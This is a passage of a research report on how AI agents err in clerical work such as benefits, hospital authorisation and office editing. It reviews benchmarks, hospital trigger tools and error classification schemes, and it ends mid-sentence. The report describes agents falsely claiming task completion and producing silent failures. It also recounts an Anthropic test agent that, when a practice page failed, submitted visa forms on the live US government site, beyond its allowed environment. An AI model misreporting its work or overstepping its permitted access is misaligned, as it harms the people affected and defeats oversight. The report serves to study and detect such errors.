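# Classifying and detecting errors by AI agents in routine administrative work

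## Clerical agents, small errors and the methods borrowed from hospitals

A routine administrative workflow is a series of steps that an office repeats for every item of the same kind, such as a claim, a referral or a change of address. A clerk reads what has come in, finds the right record, applies a rule, changes an entry and tells the person concerned. Each item, from start to finish, is called a case. Offices now give some of this work to AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task in several steps using software tools such as databases, forms and email. Many of the errors these agents make are too small to notice one at a time.

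Hospitals have had a similar problem with staff errors for decades. Their answer was the trigger tool, a list of clues that reviewers use to decide which patient records to read closely, with fixed rules for sampling, reviewing and counting. It is an obvious candidate for checking agents, though nobody seems to have tried it on clerical ones yet.

### What an agent does in a case

Hospital administration is a fair example of the work. Bedi, Welch and colleagues (2026) watched administrators for more than 100 hours before building *HEALTHADMINBENCH*, a set of test tasks for agents. The administrators routinely moved information from one system to another. A typical task is prior authorisation, in which a hospital asks an insurer to approve a treatment in advance. The agent opens the patient's electronic record, finds the diagnosis code and the doctor's identification number, fills in the form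 on the insurer's website, attaches the clinical notes, submits the request and enters the result in the patient's record.

The agent works in a loop. At each turn it receives a screenshot, or a structured list of the buttons and fields on the page, and chooses one action, such as clicking, typing, selecting from a menu or uploading a file. It then receives the updated page and chooses again, until the task is complete or it reaches its step limit. Sometimes the right action is to stop. If a document for a medical equipment order is missing or invalid, the agent should halt the order. Sending it anyway is an error, but from outside it looks the same as a correctly completed task.

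An agent log is the stored record of the agent's steps, tool calls, tool results and messages in a case. Reviewers need it because a result can look right even when the agent reached it the wrong way. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, point out that checking only outcomes can miss a wrong workflow, an unsafe use of a tool, or a breach of a rule in the agent's instructions. *AgentRx* (2026) adds wrong tool calls, skipped confirmations and misread outputs to the list of things to look for, and warns that logs can hold sensitive data. Logs will certainly hold such data in an office that deals with people's incomes and illnesses, so whoever reviews them needs the same clearance as whoever handles the files.

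### Where such systems are in use

Worcestershire County Council in England uses an agent to check the photographs, dates of birth and proofs of address that residents upload when they apply for a concessionary bus pass. Staff look at each application before the final decision. In the agent's first eight months, the council processed almost 2,500 applications and the agent checked nearly 7,500 documents, according to Lepone's *AI helps Worcestershire CC process 2,500 bus pass applications* (2026). The agent found hundreds of problems that might have caused delays. The article does not include figures for how often it passed a bad document or flagged a good one.

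Other public bodies automate more of the decision. The Kansas Department of Labor replaced a 1970s system with one that transcribes calls and adjudicates some cases automatically, leaving staff the cases that need judgment, according to PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026). FedTech's *The AI Use That's Producing Results for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that an automated decision support system at the US Department of Veterans Affairs helped cut the average time for a claim from 141 days to 81. Neither kind of automation requires a language model, so these examples are better evidence of demand for automated claims work than of agents doing it.

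Hospitals are announcing AI projects faster than they are reporting results. The health system HonorHealth has joined a programme run by the software company Qventus to develop "AI teammates" that work directly inside the patient record system (Pennic, 2026, *How HonorHealth Embeds Qventus AI Teammates to Automate EHR Workflows*). Two other health systems, each with different record software, have connected a single AI platform to their patient-access work, hoping to reduce missed appointments (Gaikwad, 2026, *Two health systems, two EHRs, one AI platform for patient access*).

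The figures from Worcestershire and Veterans Affairs measure volume and speed. An error rate is harder to get because someone has to review finished cases and work out what should have happened.

### An invented benefits office

In a hypothetical benefits office, claimants send in a form when their circumstances change, such as a new job, a change in rent, a birth or a partner moving out. An AI agent reads the form, finds the claimant's record, updates it, recalculates the payment and sends a letter with the new amount. It handles 50,000 cases a month. If it gets 1% of them wrong, that makes 500 wrong cases a month and 6,000 a year. The 1% rate is for easy arithmetic and is not an estimate of any real agent's error rate.

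These errors are unremarkable. In one, the agent records a 1 March rent increase as taking effect on 1 April. In another, it sends the letter to the claimant's previous address. In a third, it misreads one digit in a child's date of birth, so a supplement will end a year early.

Each of these is an *error*, meaning a departure from what the procedure or the facts of the case required, whether or not it harmed anyone. *Harm* is a loss to a person or an organisation, such as money, time, a missed entitlement or an injury. The same error can harm one person and not another. The wrong rent date costs most claimants a month's increase, but it costs nothing to a claimant who already receives the maximum payment. Harm can also occur without error. Someone who reports a rent increase late, under rules that forbid backdating, loses money even though the agent did everything right.

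An *omission* is a failure to do something that was due. If the agent updates the rent and recalculates the payment but never sends the letter, every entry in the record is correct, but the claimant does not learn about the deadline for appeal. Omissions are hard for a reviewer to spot because nothing on the page points to them. They can also be serious in this kind of work. Bedi and colleagues count a task as a success only if the agent completes every part of it, reasoning that a small omission can void a whole submission.

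Two further terms overlap but differ in meaning. A *low-salience error* looks like normal output and draws no attention when it happens, like the wrong rent date. A *silent failure* raises no alarm or error message, so the system reports success. For example, the letter service might reject an address, but the agent does not pass the rejection on to anyone who could act on it, and the case closes as complete.

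*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a failure in a personal-assistant agent. A logging bug saved a web server's error page where the agent expected news. The language model turned the error text into an analysis of a supposed crisis at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The system delivered the analysis as a routine digest, and every automated test passed.

### Why nobody sees them

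The most obvious reason these errors go unnoticed is that the output looks normal. The letter has the right layout and a believable amount, and the case is closed. The agent's own report is not much help either. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied agents that claim to have completed a task when the stored data show that they have not. It found that these false claims made up nearly half of all failures in some simulated settings, but only 3% in another.

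People reading the output of Wu's system caught roughly 70% of the silent failures, but the reader was presumably Wu in most cases, who built the system and knew what a sensible digest looked like. In the benefits office the reader is a claimant, and one who receives £412 when £431 was due has no other calculation to compare it with. A claimant who is overpaid may not notice, or may notice and say nothing, and may then learn of the error a year later when the office asks for the money back.

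Staff do come across wrong cases now and then, but each error is too small to prompt an inquiry. Correcting a £19 mistake takes ten minutes, while finding out how it happened takes days, and no manager would order that over £19. So the clerk corrects the entry, which removes the most visible trace of the error. A supervisor who reads 20 finished cases every working day, and recognises every error in them, will find about one a week. Five weeks of that might turn up a wrong date, a wrong address, a missing letter and two misread wages, which looks like ordinary bad luck. To see any pattern, someone would have to gather all 500 wrong cases and compare them. If 200 of them involve handwritten dates, the office has one fault to repair and a good idea of where to look for more.

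### How hospitals came to search their records

Hospitals at first relied on staff to report errors. Griffin and Resar (2009) write in *IHI Global Trigger Tool for Measuring Adverse Events*, a manual from the nonprofit Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), that "only 10 to 20 percent of errors are ever reported" and that 90 to 95% of those reported caused no harm. At these rates, 1,000 errors would produce 100 to 200 reports, of which 5 to 20 would involve harm to a patient.

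A second figure, which often appears beside this one, measures *adverse events* (unintended harm to patients from medical care) rather than errors. Staff reports pick up only 2 to 8% of adverse events among hospital inpatients, according to both Sharek's *The Emergence of the Trigger Tool as the Premier Measurement Strategy* (2012) and the systematic review *Trigger Tool–Based Automated Adverse Event Detection in Electronic Health Records*. Sharek attributes the low rate to reporting that is voluntary, takes time, falls mostly to nurses and often looks to staff like an invitation to punishment. Both figures come from settings where a person was present when something went wrong and could have reported it. When an agent handles a case alone, there may be no such person, so it would be optimistic to expect even 10% of errors to be reported.

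The alternative was to read the patients' records. Reading whole records without a guide is slow and expensive, and triggers reduce that work. A *trigger* is a clue in a record or log that suggests an error or harm and prompts a closer look, but does not prove that either occurred. A standard example is an order for naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdose. A reviewer who finds one must read the rest of the record to learn whether the ward gave the patient too much morphine, or whether the patient may have overdosed at home and received correct care on the ward.

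Griffin and Resar credit Jick with introducing the idea of using triggers in 1974. Classen later automated the method, using electronic triggers in a hospital's information system to select records for review. From 1999 the IHI combined triggers with manual review, so that hospitals without such a system could use the method. The first version covered only harm from medication. Versions for intensive care and other areas followed, and in late 2003 the IHI developed the Global Trigger Tool for adult inpatients in general. By 2009 hundreds of hospitals in several countries were using it.

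The method is still spreading. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* describes algorithms that search electronic records for signs of a missed diagnosis, such as an unexpected return to the emergency department. *Development and evaluation of a German Paediatric Trigger Tool*, published by Peters, Schulz and colleagues in August 2026, presents a version for children in hospital.

In the best-known comparison of methods, from 2011, Classen and colleagues reviewed 795 closed records from three large American teaching hospitals. By Sharek's account, the Global Trigger Tool found 354 of 393 adverse events, an algorithm that works on administrative data found 35, and staff reports found 4. The tool clearly found far more than the other two methods, but the three counts add up to exactly 393, which suggests that the total may simply be the events the three methods found between them. If so,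 the tool's 90% is a share of the known events and doesn't account for any that all three missed.

### How far anyone has tested the transfer to agents

Hospitals have long used trigger tools. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published trigger tool for the clerical work of AI agents, though some related work exists.

Advani's study comes closest to the trigger method used in hospitals. Advani counted false claims of success and also trained simple detectors that weigh the words in an agent's log. The study measured how well the detectors ranked false successes above other cases, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They scored 0.83 on one benchmark and 0.95 on another, while language models acting as judges never scored above 0.65. Advani recommends using such detectors as triage signals, much as hospitals use triggers. But the detectors worked on simulated tasks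 where the correct final state was known in advance, and they need calibration for each field of work. The benefits office would have to review many cases by hand before it could calibrate them.

*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) also proposes adapting the hospital custom of blameless case conferences to failures of clinical AI. Two clinicians independently applied its scheme to five illustrative cases and agreed on all 20 classifications, which is promising, but the set is very small. The scheme applies only after someone has found a failure, so it doesn't help find one. The paper uses "trigger" for the condition that exposed a weakness, and Wu uses the word for the event that set a failure off. Both are causes, whereas a trigger in a trigger tool is a clue. According to *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), much of the knowledge about reading agent logs in general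 is still in blog posts and internal reports.

A trigger tool for clerical agents is a proposal, and parts of the hospital version will not carry over unchanged. The Global Trigger Tool counts only physical injury, whether or not an error caused it, and excludes omissions as far as possible. For example, it counts bleeding after a patient receives a blood thinner, but not a stroke caused by untreated high blood pressure. An office auditing an agent needs to find errors before they do harm, and many of those errors will be omissions. To classify them, the office can borrow from other schemes, such as the World Health Organization's incident classes.

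Hospital triggers also have the advantage that harm tends to appear in the record reviewers are reading, because the patient is still in the hospital and staff write down abnormal blood test results. If a claimant is underpaid and does not complain, the benefits office's files contain no sign of the harm. The agent log partly compensates because it stores every step the agent took, which a patient record does not do for a nurse, but it cannot show that the rent on the form was a misprint.

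Wrong cases at the benefits office are also rarer than adverse events were in the 2011 study. A third of the patients in that study had suffered an adverse event, so the 20 records a month that the IHI recommends reviewing would include six or seven such patients. A review of 20 random cases a month at the benefits office would include one wrong case about every five months.

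## What mistakes AI agents make in administrative tasks

In 2026 tests of administrative work, agents had error rates far above the 1% assumed for the benefits office, and on the hardest tests they failed most of the cases. Rates in a working office should be lower, because researchers choose difficult tasks (a test that every model passes can't be used to compare them) and AI companies have released stronger models since most of these tests. The kinds of mistake will probably stay relevant longer than these rates, though the mix changes as models improve, and crashes tend to disappear first.

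### Correct steps and failed cases

HealthAdminBench, published by Bedi and colleagues in April 2026, contains 135 hospital tasks. Of these, 60 are prior authorisations, 60 are appeals and denials, and 15 are orders for medical equipment. In the appeals and denials tasks, an insurer has refused to pay, and the agent must work out whether to write the money off, resubmit the claim or appeal. Practising administrators helped design the tasks, and two hospital billing specialists audited a sample of 40.

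The researchers split the tasks into 1,698 small checks. For 1,177 of these, a program reads the final state of the simulated systems, for example to confirm that the agent entered the right member number. A language model (GPT-5.4) marks the other 521 as pass or fail. These mostly concern free text, such as the reasons for an appeal. When the researchers tested this marking on 60 answers, they found 93.3% agreement, so a few of the text scores are probably wrong.

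The five models tested were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen 3.5. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's computer-use software, had the highest completion rate, passing every check on 36.3% of tasks. GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's equivalent software, passed the largest share of individual checks, 82.8%, but completed only about 27% of tasks.

Much of that gap is multiplication. A task has 12.6 checks on average. If an agent passed each check with a probability of 0.828, independently of the others, its chance of passing all the checks in an average task would be

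0.828^12.6 ≈ 0.09

or about 9%. GPT-5.4 did roughly three times better than that, which suggests that its failures bunched together in some tasks and left others clean. Differences in difficulty explain part of the bunching, and an early mistake can also spoil the steps that depend on it. A reviewer who finds one error in a case therefore has good reason to look for a second one there.

Success also varied with the kind of step. The table gives the share of checks that the two agents passed when they ran in their makers' own software.

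| Kind of step | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding information | 96.5% | 96.1% |
| Moving documents between systems | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Filling in forms | 88.9% | 84.9% |
| Writing notes | 74.3% | 84.4% |
| Taking the final action, such as submitting or choosing an outcome | 70.7% | 66.2% |
| Applying clinical or operational knowledge | 61.3% | 77.0% |

Both agents found information almost every time but did much worse at applying rules and completing cases. In the benefits office, an agent might similarly read the new rent and its start date correctly but apply the wrong backdating rule. A reviewer who only compares the record with the form would miss this error, because the two match.

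The software around the model also made a large difference. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 11 of the 15 equipment orders in Anthropic's software and none in the software the researchers had written. An error rate applies to a particular combination of model and software, so an office that changes either one needs to measure it again.

*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, May 2026) puts more weight on following written rules. It has 75 tasks in three kinds of work: requesting authorisation for a hospital, reviewing such requests for an insurer, and care management, in which a nurse contacts a patient and writes a care plan. The agent works with 20 simulated applications and a handbook of 1,290 documents. It cannot undo a step after submitting it or passing it on. A case passes only if the final records satisfy fixed checks and a language model, marking against written criteria, approves the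 work.

The researchers tested 30 combinations of model and software. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code, completed 28.0% of tasks, while GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex completed 20.9%. They ran every task three times. The repeated runs are more useful to an auditor than the averages. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 11 of 25 insurer review tasks at least once, and 10 of those in all three runs. It completed 12 of 25 care management tasks at least once, but only one in all three runs.

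Errors in work like the insurer reviews should recur whenever a similar case arrives, so one repair may fix many cases. In work like care management, the agent may get the same case right on one run and wrong on the next. One successful trial run is therefore weak evidence that the next will succeed, and a reviewer who reruns a wrong case and gets the right answer cannot conclude that the fault is gone.

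When an agent worked through all the tasks in a single session, its success rate fell to 3.8%. An office can avoid this by starting a new session for each case, but it has less control over the other party to a transaction. When Chen and colleagues ran the hospital's and the insurer's sides together from start to finish, the agents that had done best on prior authorisation completed none of the cases.

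### Unfinished cases and finished ones that are wrong

Even without knowing the right answer, anyone can see that an agent has failed when the program crashes, a website rejects the form, or the agent reaches its step limit with the case still open. Other results look finished but are wrong, and to detect them someone has to know the right answer or work it out. A success rate doesn't separate these two kinds of failure, which makes it less useful for planning a review.

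Bedi and colleagues manually reviewed Claude Opus 4.6's logs and found that three recurring problems accounted for most of the errors. The other models showed similar patterns.

One cause of failure was that the agent did not know in advance what information it would need. It would leave the patient's record, open the insurer's form, and find a question whose answer was in the record. The agents rarely went back to look, as a person would, and often used up their remaining steps instead. This failure is easy to find because the case stays open and the log ends at the step limit.

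Agents also often skipped downloading and uploading files, though they had the tools to do it. The agents in the table passed more than 92% of the document checks, so this problem was probably worst in the researchers' own software, where Claude Opus 4.6 passed only 49.3%. If the insurer's website requires a file, it will reject a request without one. Otherwise, the agent receives a confirmation, and the omission is discovered only when the insurer asks for the notes or refuses the treatment.

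The remaining problem was memory. The agents typically saw only their most recent steps and had a notepad for anything they would need later. They often failed to write down key details, which caused errors in later steps. Suppose the benefits agent reads on page one of the form that the rent rose on 1 March, and reaches the date field 20 steps later without having noted the date. The same lapse could lead it to leave the field blank, which the software will probably reject, or to enter 1 April, in which case the case closes normally and nobody notices the error.

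*OdysseyBench* (Wang, Han and colleagues, August 2025) contains 602 office tasks in which the agent has to find the facts it needs in a long conversation between a user and an assistant, then do the job with Word, Excel, PDF files, email and a calendar. The researchers adapted 300 tasks from an earlier test and generated 302 new ones, in which the conversation runs over at least five days and includes small talk. They score the agent by checking all the files saved after the task, and its closing message does not count.

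Agents needed a condensed, coherent record of the earlier conversation to do well. The same problem arises when a benefits claimant gives the new rent in one email and its start date in another. Real claimants are probably harder to follow than the conversations in the test, because a language model wrote those and few people write to a benefits office so tidily.

Many failures of this kind seem to come from not knowing the local procedure, which a new member of staff would not know either, rather than from a limit of the model. Agents in HealthAdminBench did better when their instructions included general guidance on using the websites. Bedi and colleagues also trained Qwen 3.5 on 100 of their tasks and tested it on the other 35. It completed 40%, which was 23 percentage points more than before the training and over 14 more than Claude Opus 4.6, though this was a small test.

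### What remains when the crashes are gone

*Mind the Gap* (2026), a Microsoft Research study from June, shows how the balance between visible and hidden failures shifts. It uses 200 practical tasks from China's National Computer Rank Examination, which certifies people's skill with office software. The candidate receives a Word, Excel or PowerPoint file and a list of changes to make, and a program checks the result against about 36 criteria on average. Each criterion is small. For example, one awards 0.8 points out of 100 if a particular phrase is in the right font. Unlike the hospital tests, this one gives partial credit, so its percentages are not comparable with theirs.

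The researchers first gave each model a single attempt to write a program that would edit the file, with no chance to run it. Claude Opus 4.7 earned 36.6% of the points and GPT-5.5 36.2%. Many of the lost points came from crashes, and nearly four in ten of Claude Opus 4.7's programs failed to run.

The same two models then worked as agents that could run their programs, read the error messages and try again. This time, 98 to 99% of their programs ran without crashing, and scores rose to 53.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and 68.8% for GPT-5.5 in Codex. The retries do not account for all of the improvement, because the agents also had wider access to Office's own automation tools.

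Most of the remaining errors were wrong operations in programs that ran without raising an error. If all checks carried equal weight, a score of 68.8% would mean that the average file failed about 11 of its 36 checks. The tasks were possible, since answers that exam candidates had posted online scored 95.5%.

An agent can respond to an error message by retrying, but retrying doesn't fix an operation that is valid but wrong, because such an operation produces no message. An office that counted only crashes would have rated these agents at 98% or better.

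The study is weaker evidence about the content of administrative records, because more than half of its criteria concern text formatting and page layout, while 2.4% concern formulas and data. A wrong font in a letter does not harm the claimant. The pattern probably also holds for amounts and dates, since a spreadsheet formula works the same way on the wrong column as on the right one, but few of the exam's criteria test this.

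### Damage from repeated editing

All these tests mark a task once, at the end. Administrative records last for years, and many different cases change them. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured what happens to a document over a long series of edits. Their test, DELEGATE-52, covers documents from 52 fields of work, from accounting to music notation. It avoids the need for a correct answer to every edit by using changes that the model can reverse:

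1. The researchers take a real document, such as the accounting ledger of a non-profit organisation called Hack Club.
2. They instruct a model to transform it, for example by splitting the ledger into separate files for each category of expense.
3. In a new session, they give the model those files and instruct it to undo the change, in this case by merging them into one ledger in date order.
4. A program compares the result with the original. A model that made no mistakes would have restored the ledger exactly.
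5. The result becomes the starting document for another pair of edits. After ten pairs, the document has been through 20 edits.

The score after *k* edits (*k*/2 pairs) measures how similar the document still is to the original, and 100% means that nothing of substance has changed. Each field has its own comparison program, because ordinary text comparison treats a harmless rewording and a wrong number alike. The program for recipes breaks a recipe into ingredients, steps and tips. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg does not lower the score, while changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot.

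They also tried an easier method, which was to have GPT-5.4 judge how similar two versions were. Its ratings agreed only moderately with the programs' scores, and no general-purpose measure they tried explained more than a quarter of the variation in those scores. This is relevant to any office that plans to have one language model check another's edits.

The researchers tested 19 models in April 2026. All of them lost content, and the losses grew with every pair of edits.

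| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |

These three models, the best of the 19, had corrupted an average of about 25% of the content by the end. The average across all 19 was 50%. The percentages are weighted scores, so a loss of 25% does not mean that one word in four was wrong. Laban and colleagues describe the errors as sparse but severe, so a reviewer who reads only a page or two could miss a serious one.

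A short trial would have missed much of this decline. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits, at 91.5% and 91.1%, but fell to 48.3% and 64.1% after 20. Results also depended on the type of document. Seventeen of the 19 models handled Python code without loss, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98% after 20 edits in only 11 of the 52 fields.

How far this applies to the benefits office depends on how its agent makes changes. In the main test, the model received the documents as text and wrote out whole new versions, so any line could change by accident. An agent that updates one field through a form leaves the rest of the record alone. The risk is greater when an agent rewrites case notes, a payment spreadsheet or a long letter. These errors can also fall outside the part the agent was told to change, so a reviewer who confirms that the new rent is in the notes may not notice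 that a sentence about the claimant's disability has disappeared.

Laban and colleagues gave four models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code. All four did worse with the tools than they had without them, by an average of 6 percentage points, and GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. The models mostly wrote out whole files, even though they could have run code, such as a search-and-replace command, to change only part of the text. The researchers point out that their setup was simple, so a better-designed agent might well avoid some of the damage.

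The method can also undercount errors. One of the edits converts the ledger's amounts to euros. If a model used the same wrong exchange rate to convert them and to convert them back, the ledger would end up intact and the score would show no loss, even though the euro amounts would have been wrong.

### Wrong information that looks right

The documents in DELEGATE-52 were sound when the model received them, but an office agent also depends on databases and lookup services that are sometimes wrong. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do with a tool result that is plausible and correctly formatted but false. In the paper's example, a user mostly watches local football videos, one of which mentions fan tokens that use blockchain technology. A profile service used to label this user's interest as "local sports". After an update it returns "blockchain" with no error message,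 and the agent then makes recommendations for the wrong interest.

Their October 2026 test starts from recorded runs of nine online-shopping workflows that people had designed. In each run, the researchers choose a value that later steps depend on. They prepare three versions of the log up to that point: one with the correct value, one with a plausible wrong value, and one with an obvious failure, such as an error message. The agent receives one version as its own history and continues the task. The tools give the same recorded answers every time, so all the agents face the same situation. There are 167 such points, which makes 501 test cases.

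The planted values are wrong in ways that a clerk would recognise. Some are neighbouring categories, or categories that are too broad or too narrow. Some are similar people or products, or numbers in the next band. Others differ from the correct value in a single attribute, or are terms that resemble the right one but mean something else. In the benefits office, a planted value might be the record of another claimant with the same surname, or the income band just above the correct one.

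Across ten recent models, the success rate with a plausible wrong value was about half the rate with the correct value. Obvious failures did less harm in every comparison. A lookup service in office software therefore gives the agent a better chance if it returns an error when the result is uncertain than if it returns the most likely value.

The agents failed at three successive points. They often did not recognise that the value might be wrong. When they did, they did not always fetch it again, and some that fetched the correct value still did not use it in the final answer. When the researchers added a step that prompted agents to inspect the values they had received, the agents noticed more of the errors and fetched more values again, but the final success rate improved only a little. In an agent's log, a remark such as "this figure looks inconsistent" may therefore appear a few lines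 above a decision that still uses the figure.

Real offices are harder than the test in at least one respect. In RITE, an agent can get the right value by repeating the call, but a benefits database that holds the wrong rent will return the same wrong rent every time. The researchers also left out outdated values, because nothing available to the agent would have revealed the problem. Old addresses and last year's rates are probably among the most common false values in an office, which makes this the most relevant type of error for administrative work. RITE also does not measure how often tools are wrong, because the researchers planted every error.

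Correct information can lead to different decisions depending on its file format. In *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested four document-processing systems on the same content in four file formats, in 48,000 runs. The decision changed with the format in about 41% of instances, and accuracy fell by more than 50% in the worst combination. The outputs could still be complete and correctly laid out.

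In their leading example, a system running on the older model GPT-4o had to decide which of two patients should receive care first, when nothing in the medical information favoured either one. The system correctly answered that they had equal priority when the facts were in a plain text file, but chose Patient A based on the patients' jobs when the same facts were in a CSV table. Some of the 41% may be ordinary variation, since the systems also changed their decisions when the researchers repeated a run. Either way, two claimants with identical circumstances could receive different decisions, and someone reading only one of the letters would see nothing wrong.

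### Twenty visa applications

Most of the evidence on clerical errors comes from simulations, but in 2026, agents that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 temporary visa applications on the US State Department's live website. They submitted one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026).

*Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports on a model whose task was to complete a practice version of a government form. When the practice page failed to load, or the model closed it, the model went to the real site and submitted the form there. The applications were incomplete, and the State Department processed none of them.

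As with the equipment orders in HealthAdminBench, where the right response to a missing document is to stop, the agent should have reported that it could not continue without a practice form. Even if it had filled in every field perfectly, the application would still have been an error because it went to the wrong place. A review that checked only what the agent had typed would have missed this. The State Department may also have been unable to tell the incomplete application from any other.

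Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website among several kinds of unintended action. Anthropic withholds the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request. It considers the real-world impact of the cases it has identified minimal and has notified each government agency concerned.

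According to both press accounts, Anthropic found the applications by looking back through its own records. EconoTimes credits reviews of the agents' logs, while Cross credits an internal audit that began in July. Neither mentions an alert at the time of submission. If the July date is right, 19 of the 20 applications were submitted after the audit began. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

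## Building a classification of errors

An office that has found 50 wrong cases must sort them to see which fault to fix first. If one reviewer files a late rent increase under "wrong date" and another files the same kind of error under "underpayment", the office will mistake one large problem for two small ones. A coding scheme gives every reviewer the same questions and short list of answers. Hospitals have schemes for classifying what went wrong for the patient, and software researchers have schemes for classifying what went wrong inside an agent. Nobody appears to have combined the two for clerical work, so the combined scheme in this section is a proposal.

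### The WHO framework

The World Health Organization (WHO) spent three years developing a common vocabulary for health care incidents, meaning events that harmed a patient unnecessarily or could have done so. WHO's *Conceptual Framework for the International Classification for Patient Safety* (2009) divides the facts about an incident into ten classes. One class, the incident type, covers what happened, and others cover the outcome for the patient, the contributing factors and how someone discovered the incident. If a clinic loses a referral letter, the loss goes in one class, the harm to the patient in another, and the front-desk staff shortage in a third. The clinic can therefore count lost letters before anyone agrees on why it loses them.

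Most of the 13 incident types concern clinical matters such as medication, blood products and falls. Two cover paperwork, and for these the coder picks one entry from each of two lists.

| Incident type | What it concerns | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical administration | Handover, appointment, waiting list, referral or consultation, admission, discharge, transfer of care, response to emergency, task allocation, consent, patient identification | Not performed when indicated; incomplete or inadequate; unavailable; wrong patient; wrong process or service |
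| Documentation | Orders, medical records, checklists, forms, instructions, labels, letters and emails, reports and images | Missing or unavailable; delay in access; wrong patient or wrong document; unclear, ambiguous, illegible or incomplete information |

A coder records a referral that nobody sent as "referral, not performed when indicated" and a letter in another patient's file as "letter, wrong patient". Clinical administration has 11 processes and five problems, which give 55 combinations, and documentation gives another 32, but the coder only has to remember two short lists at a time.

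This layout also makes the framework easy to adapt. A benefits office can keep the problems and replace WHO's processes with its own, such as opening a claim, changing a record or sending a letter. It would have to add payments, which WHO's administrative processes don't include.

WHO described the framework as "not yet a complete classification", and its web page for *The conceptual framework for the international classification for patient safety* (2009) calls the framework an information model, not a classification. The support for it is mostly expert opinion. In an online survey, 253 specialists answered the first round and 75 of them answered the second, and further panels judged the framework fit for its purpose. These judgements do not show whether two people who read the same incident report would choose the same code.

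WHO's later *Minimal Information Model User Guide* describes a smaller, simpler tool for recording only the facts needed to learn from an incident, intended partly for countries that had not begun to collect reports nationally. WHO also decided to include a taxonomy of quality and safety events in ICD-11, the eleventh revision of its classification of diseases. *A World Health Organization field trial assessing a proposed ICD-11 framework* (2017), a summary on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, reports that researchers tested the taxonomy on 45 short case descriptions. The 2009 lists are still a practical place to start for clerical errors because they name the administrative processes one by one.

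### What clerks get wrong

Research on errors in health care has mostly dealt with doctors, nurses and pharmacists. *Incident reports involving hospital administrative staff* (Akiyama, Akiyama and colleagues, 2020) looked for clerks' errors in a Japanese national database of 30,823 incident reports from April 2010 to March 2019. Administrative staff filed 88 of these reports, and the researchers removed three that concerned pharmacists, leaving 85.

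Administrative staff made up 10.5% of the Japanese hospital workforce in 2017, yet they filed fewer than 0.3% of these reports. Clerks have fewer chances than nurses to injure someone, but under-reporting probably explains much of the gap. Reporting was voluntary, most administrative staff were temporary or part-time, and hospitals chose which reports to pass on. The reports are therefore useful as a list of what can happen, but they are very weak evidence of how often it does.

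| Category | Direct effect on care | Indirect effect on care |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions entered for a doctor | 24 | 0 |
| System administration, information and documentation | 7 | 22 |
| Questions and measurements at intake | 5 | 0 |
| Reception | 0 | 9 |
| Errors by co-workers | 0 | 8 |
| Accounting | 0 | 6 |
| Other | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 39 | 46 |

Some of the individual reports describe serious errors. One clerk swapped a patient's height and weight in the electronic chart, and a doctor prescribed an anticancer drug based on the wrong figure before someone noticed. Another phoned to say that the day's chemotherapy would go ahead when it had been cancelled. A third put a blood-type sticker on the wrong patient's chart. All three tasks are ordinary clerical work, and an agent could make the same mistakes.

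As a coding scheme, though, the Japanese categories mix different criteria, which an office should avoid. "Accounting" is a place of work, "prescriptions" is a task, and "errors by co-workers" depends on who made the mistake. The eight reports in that last category include doctors' and nurses' errors that a clerk found. A wrong name at reception and a wrong name in accounting go into different categories, even though the same fix might prevent both.

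Akiyama and colleagues handled mistaken identity better. They recorded it as a separate yes or no for every report, so they could count it across all categories. They found it in 14 of the 85 reports, 12 of which involved errors with an indirect effect.

A family doctor's surgery is more like an ordinary office than a hospital ward is. *An international taxonomy for errors in general practice* (Makeham, County and colleagues, 2002) classifies 429 reports from doctors in Australia and five other countries, after excluding six that did not describe an error. The classification started from an earlier American pilot by Dovey and colleagues and grew, as reports came in, to 171 types of error on five levels. Office administration accounted for 81 of the reports (19%) and is divided into filing, incomplete charts, the patient's path through the system, message handling, appointments and the safety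 of the premises.

Payment errors are a separate category that covers insurance claims, electronic payments and charges for care the patient never received. The reports included only five. Doctors wrote all the reports, and a doctor notices a missing chart sooner than a wrongly processed insurance claim, so this count can't be used to estimate how often claims go wrong.

Two of the Australian reports share the code for the patient's path through the system. In one, staff called patients into the wrong doctor's room. In the other, an emergency department gave an elderly patient low priority, and the patient fell during the long wait and broke a hip. Errors of the same type can differ in seriousness, so an office should grade harm in a separate field.

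*Classification of medical errors and preventable adverse events in primary care* (2002) draws on seven earlier studies and sorts process errors into four groups: clinician, communication, administration and "blunt end" (outside pressures such as insurers' and government rules). It further divides administration into clinician, pharmacy, ancillary providers such as physiotherapists, and the office. A manager can tell from these codes where an error occurred, but not what happened. WHO's problem list is better for an audit because each entry names a fault that a reviewer can look for.

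### How researchers classify agent failures

The most detailed scheme for agents dates from October 2026. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, give each failure four codes:

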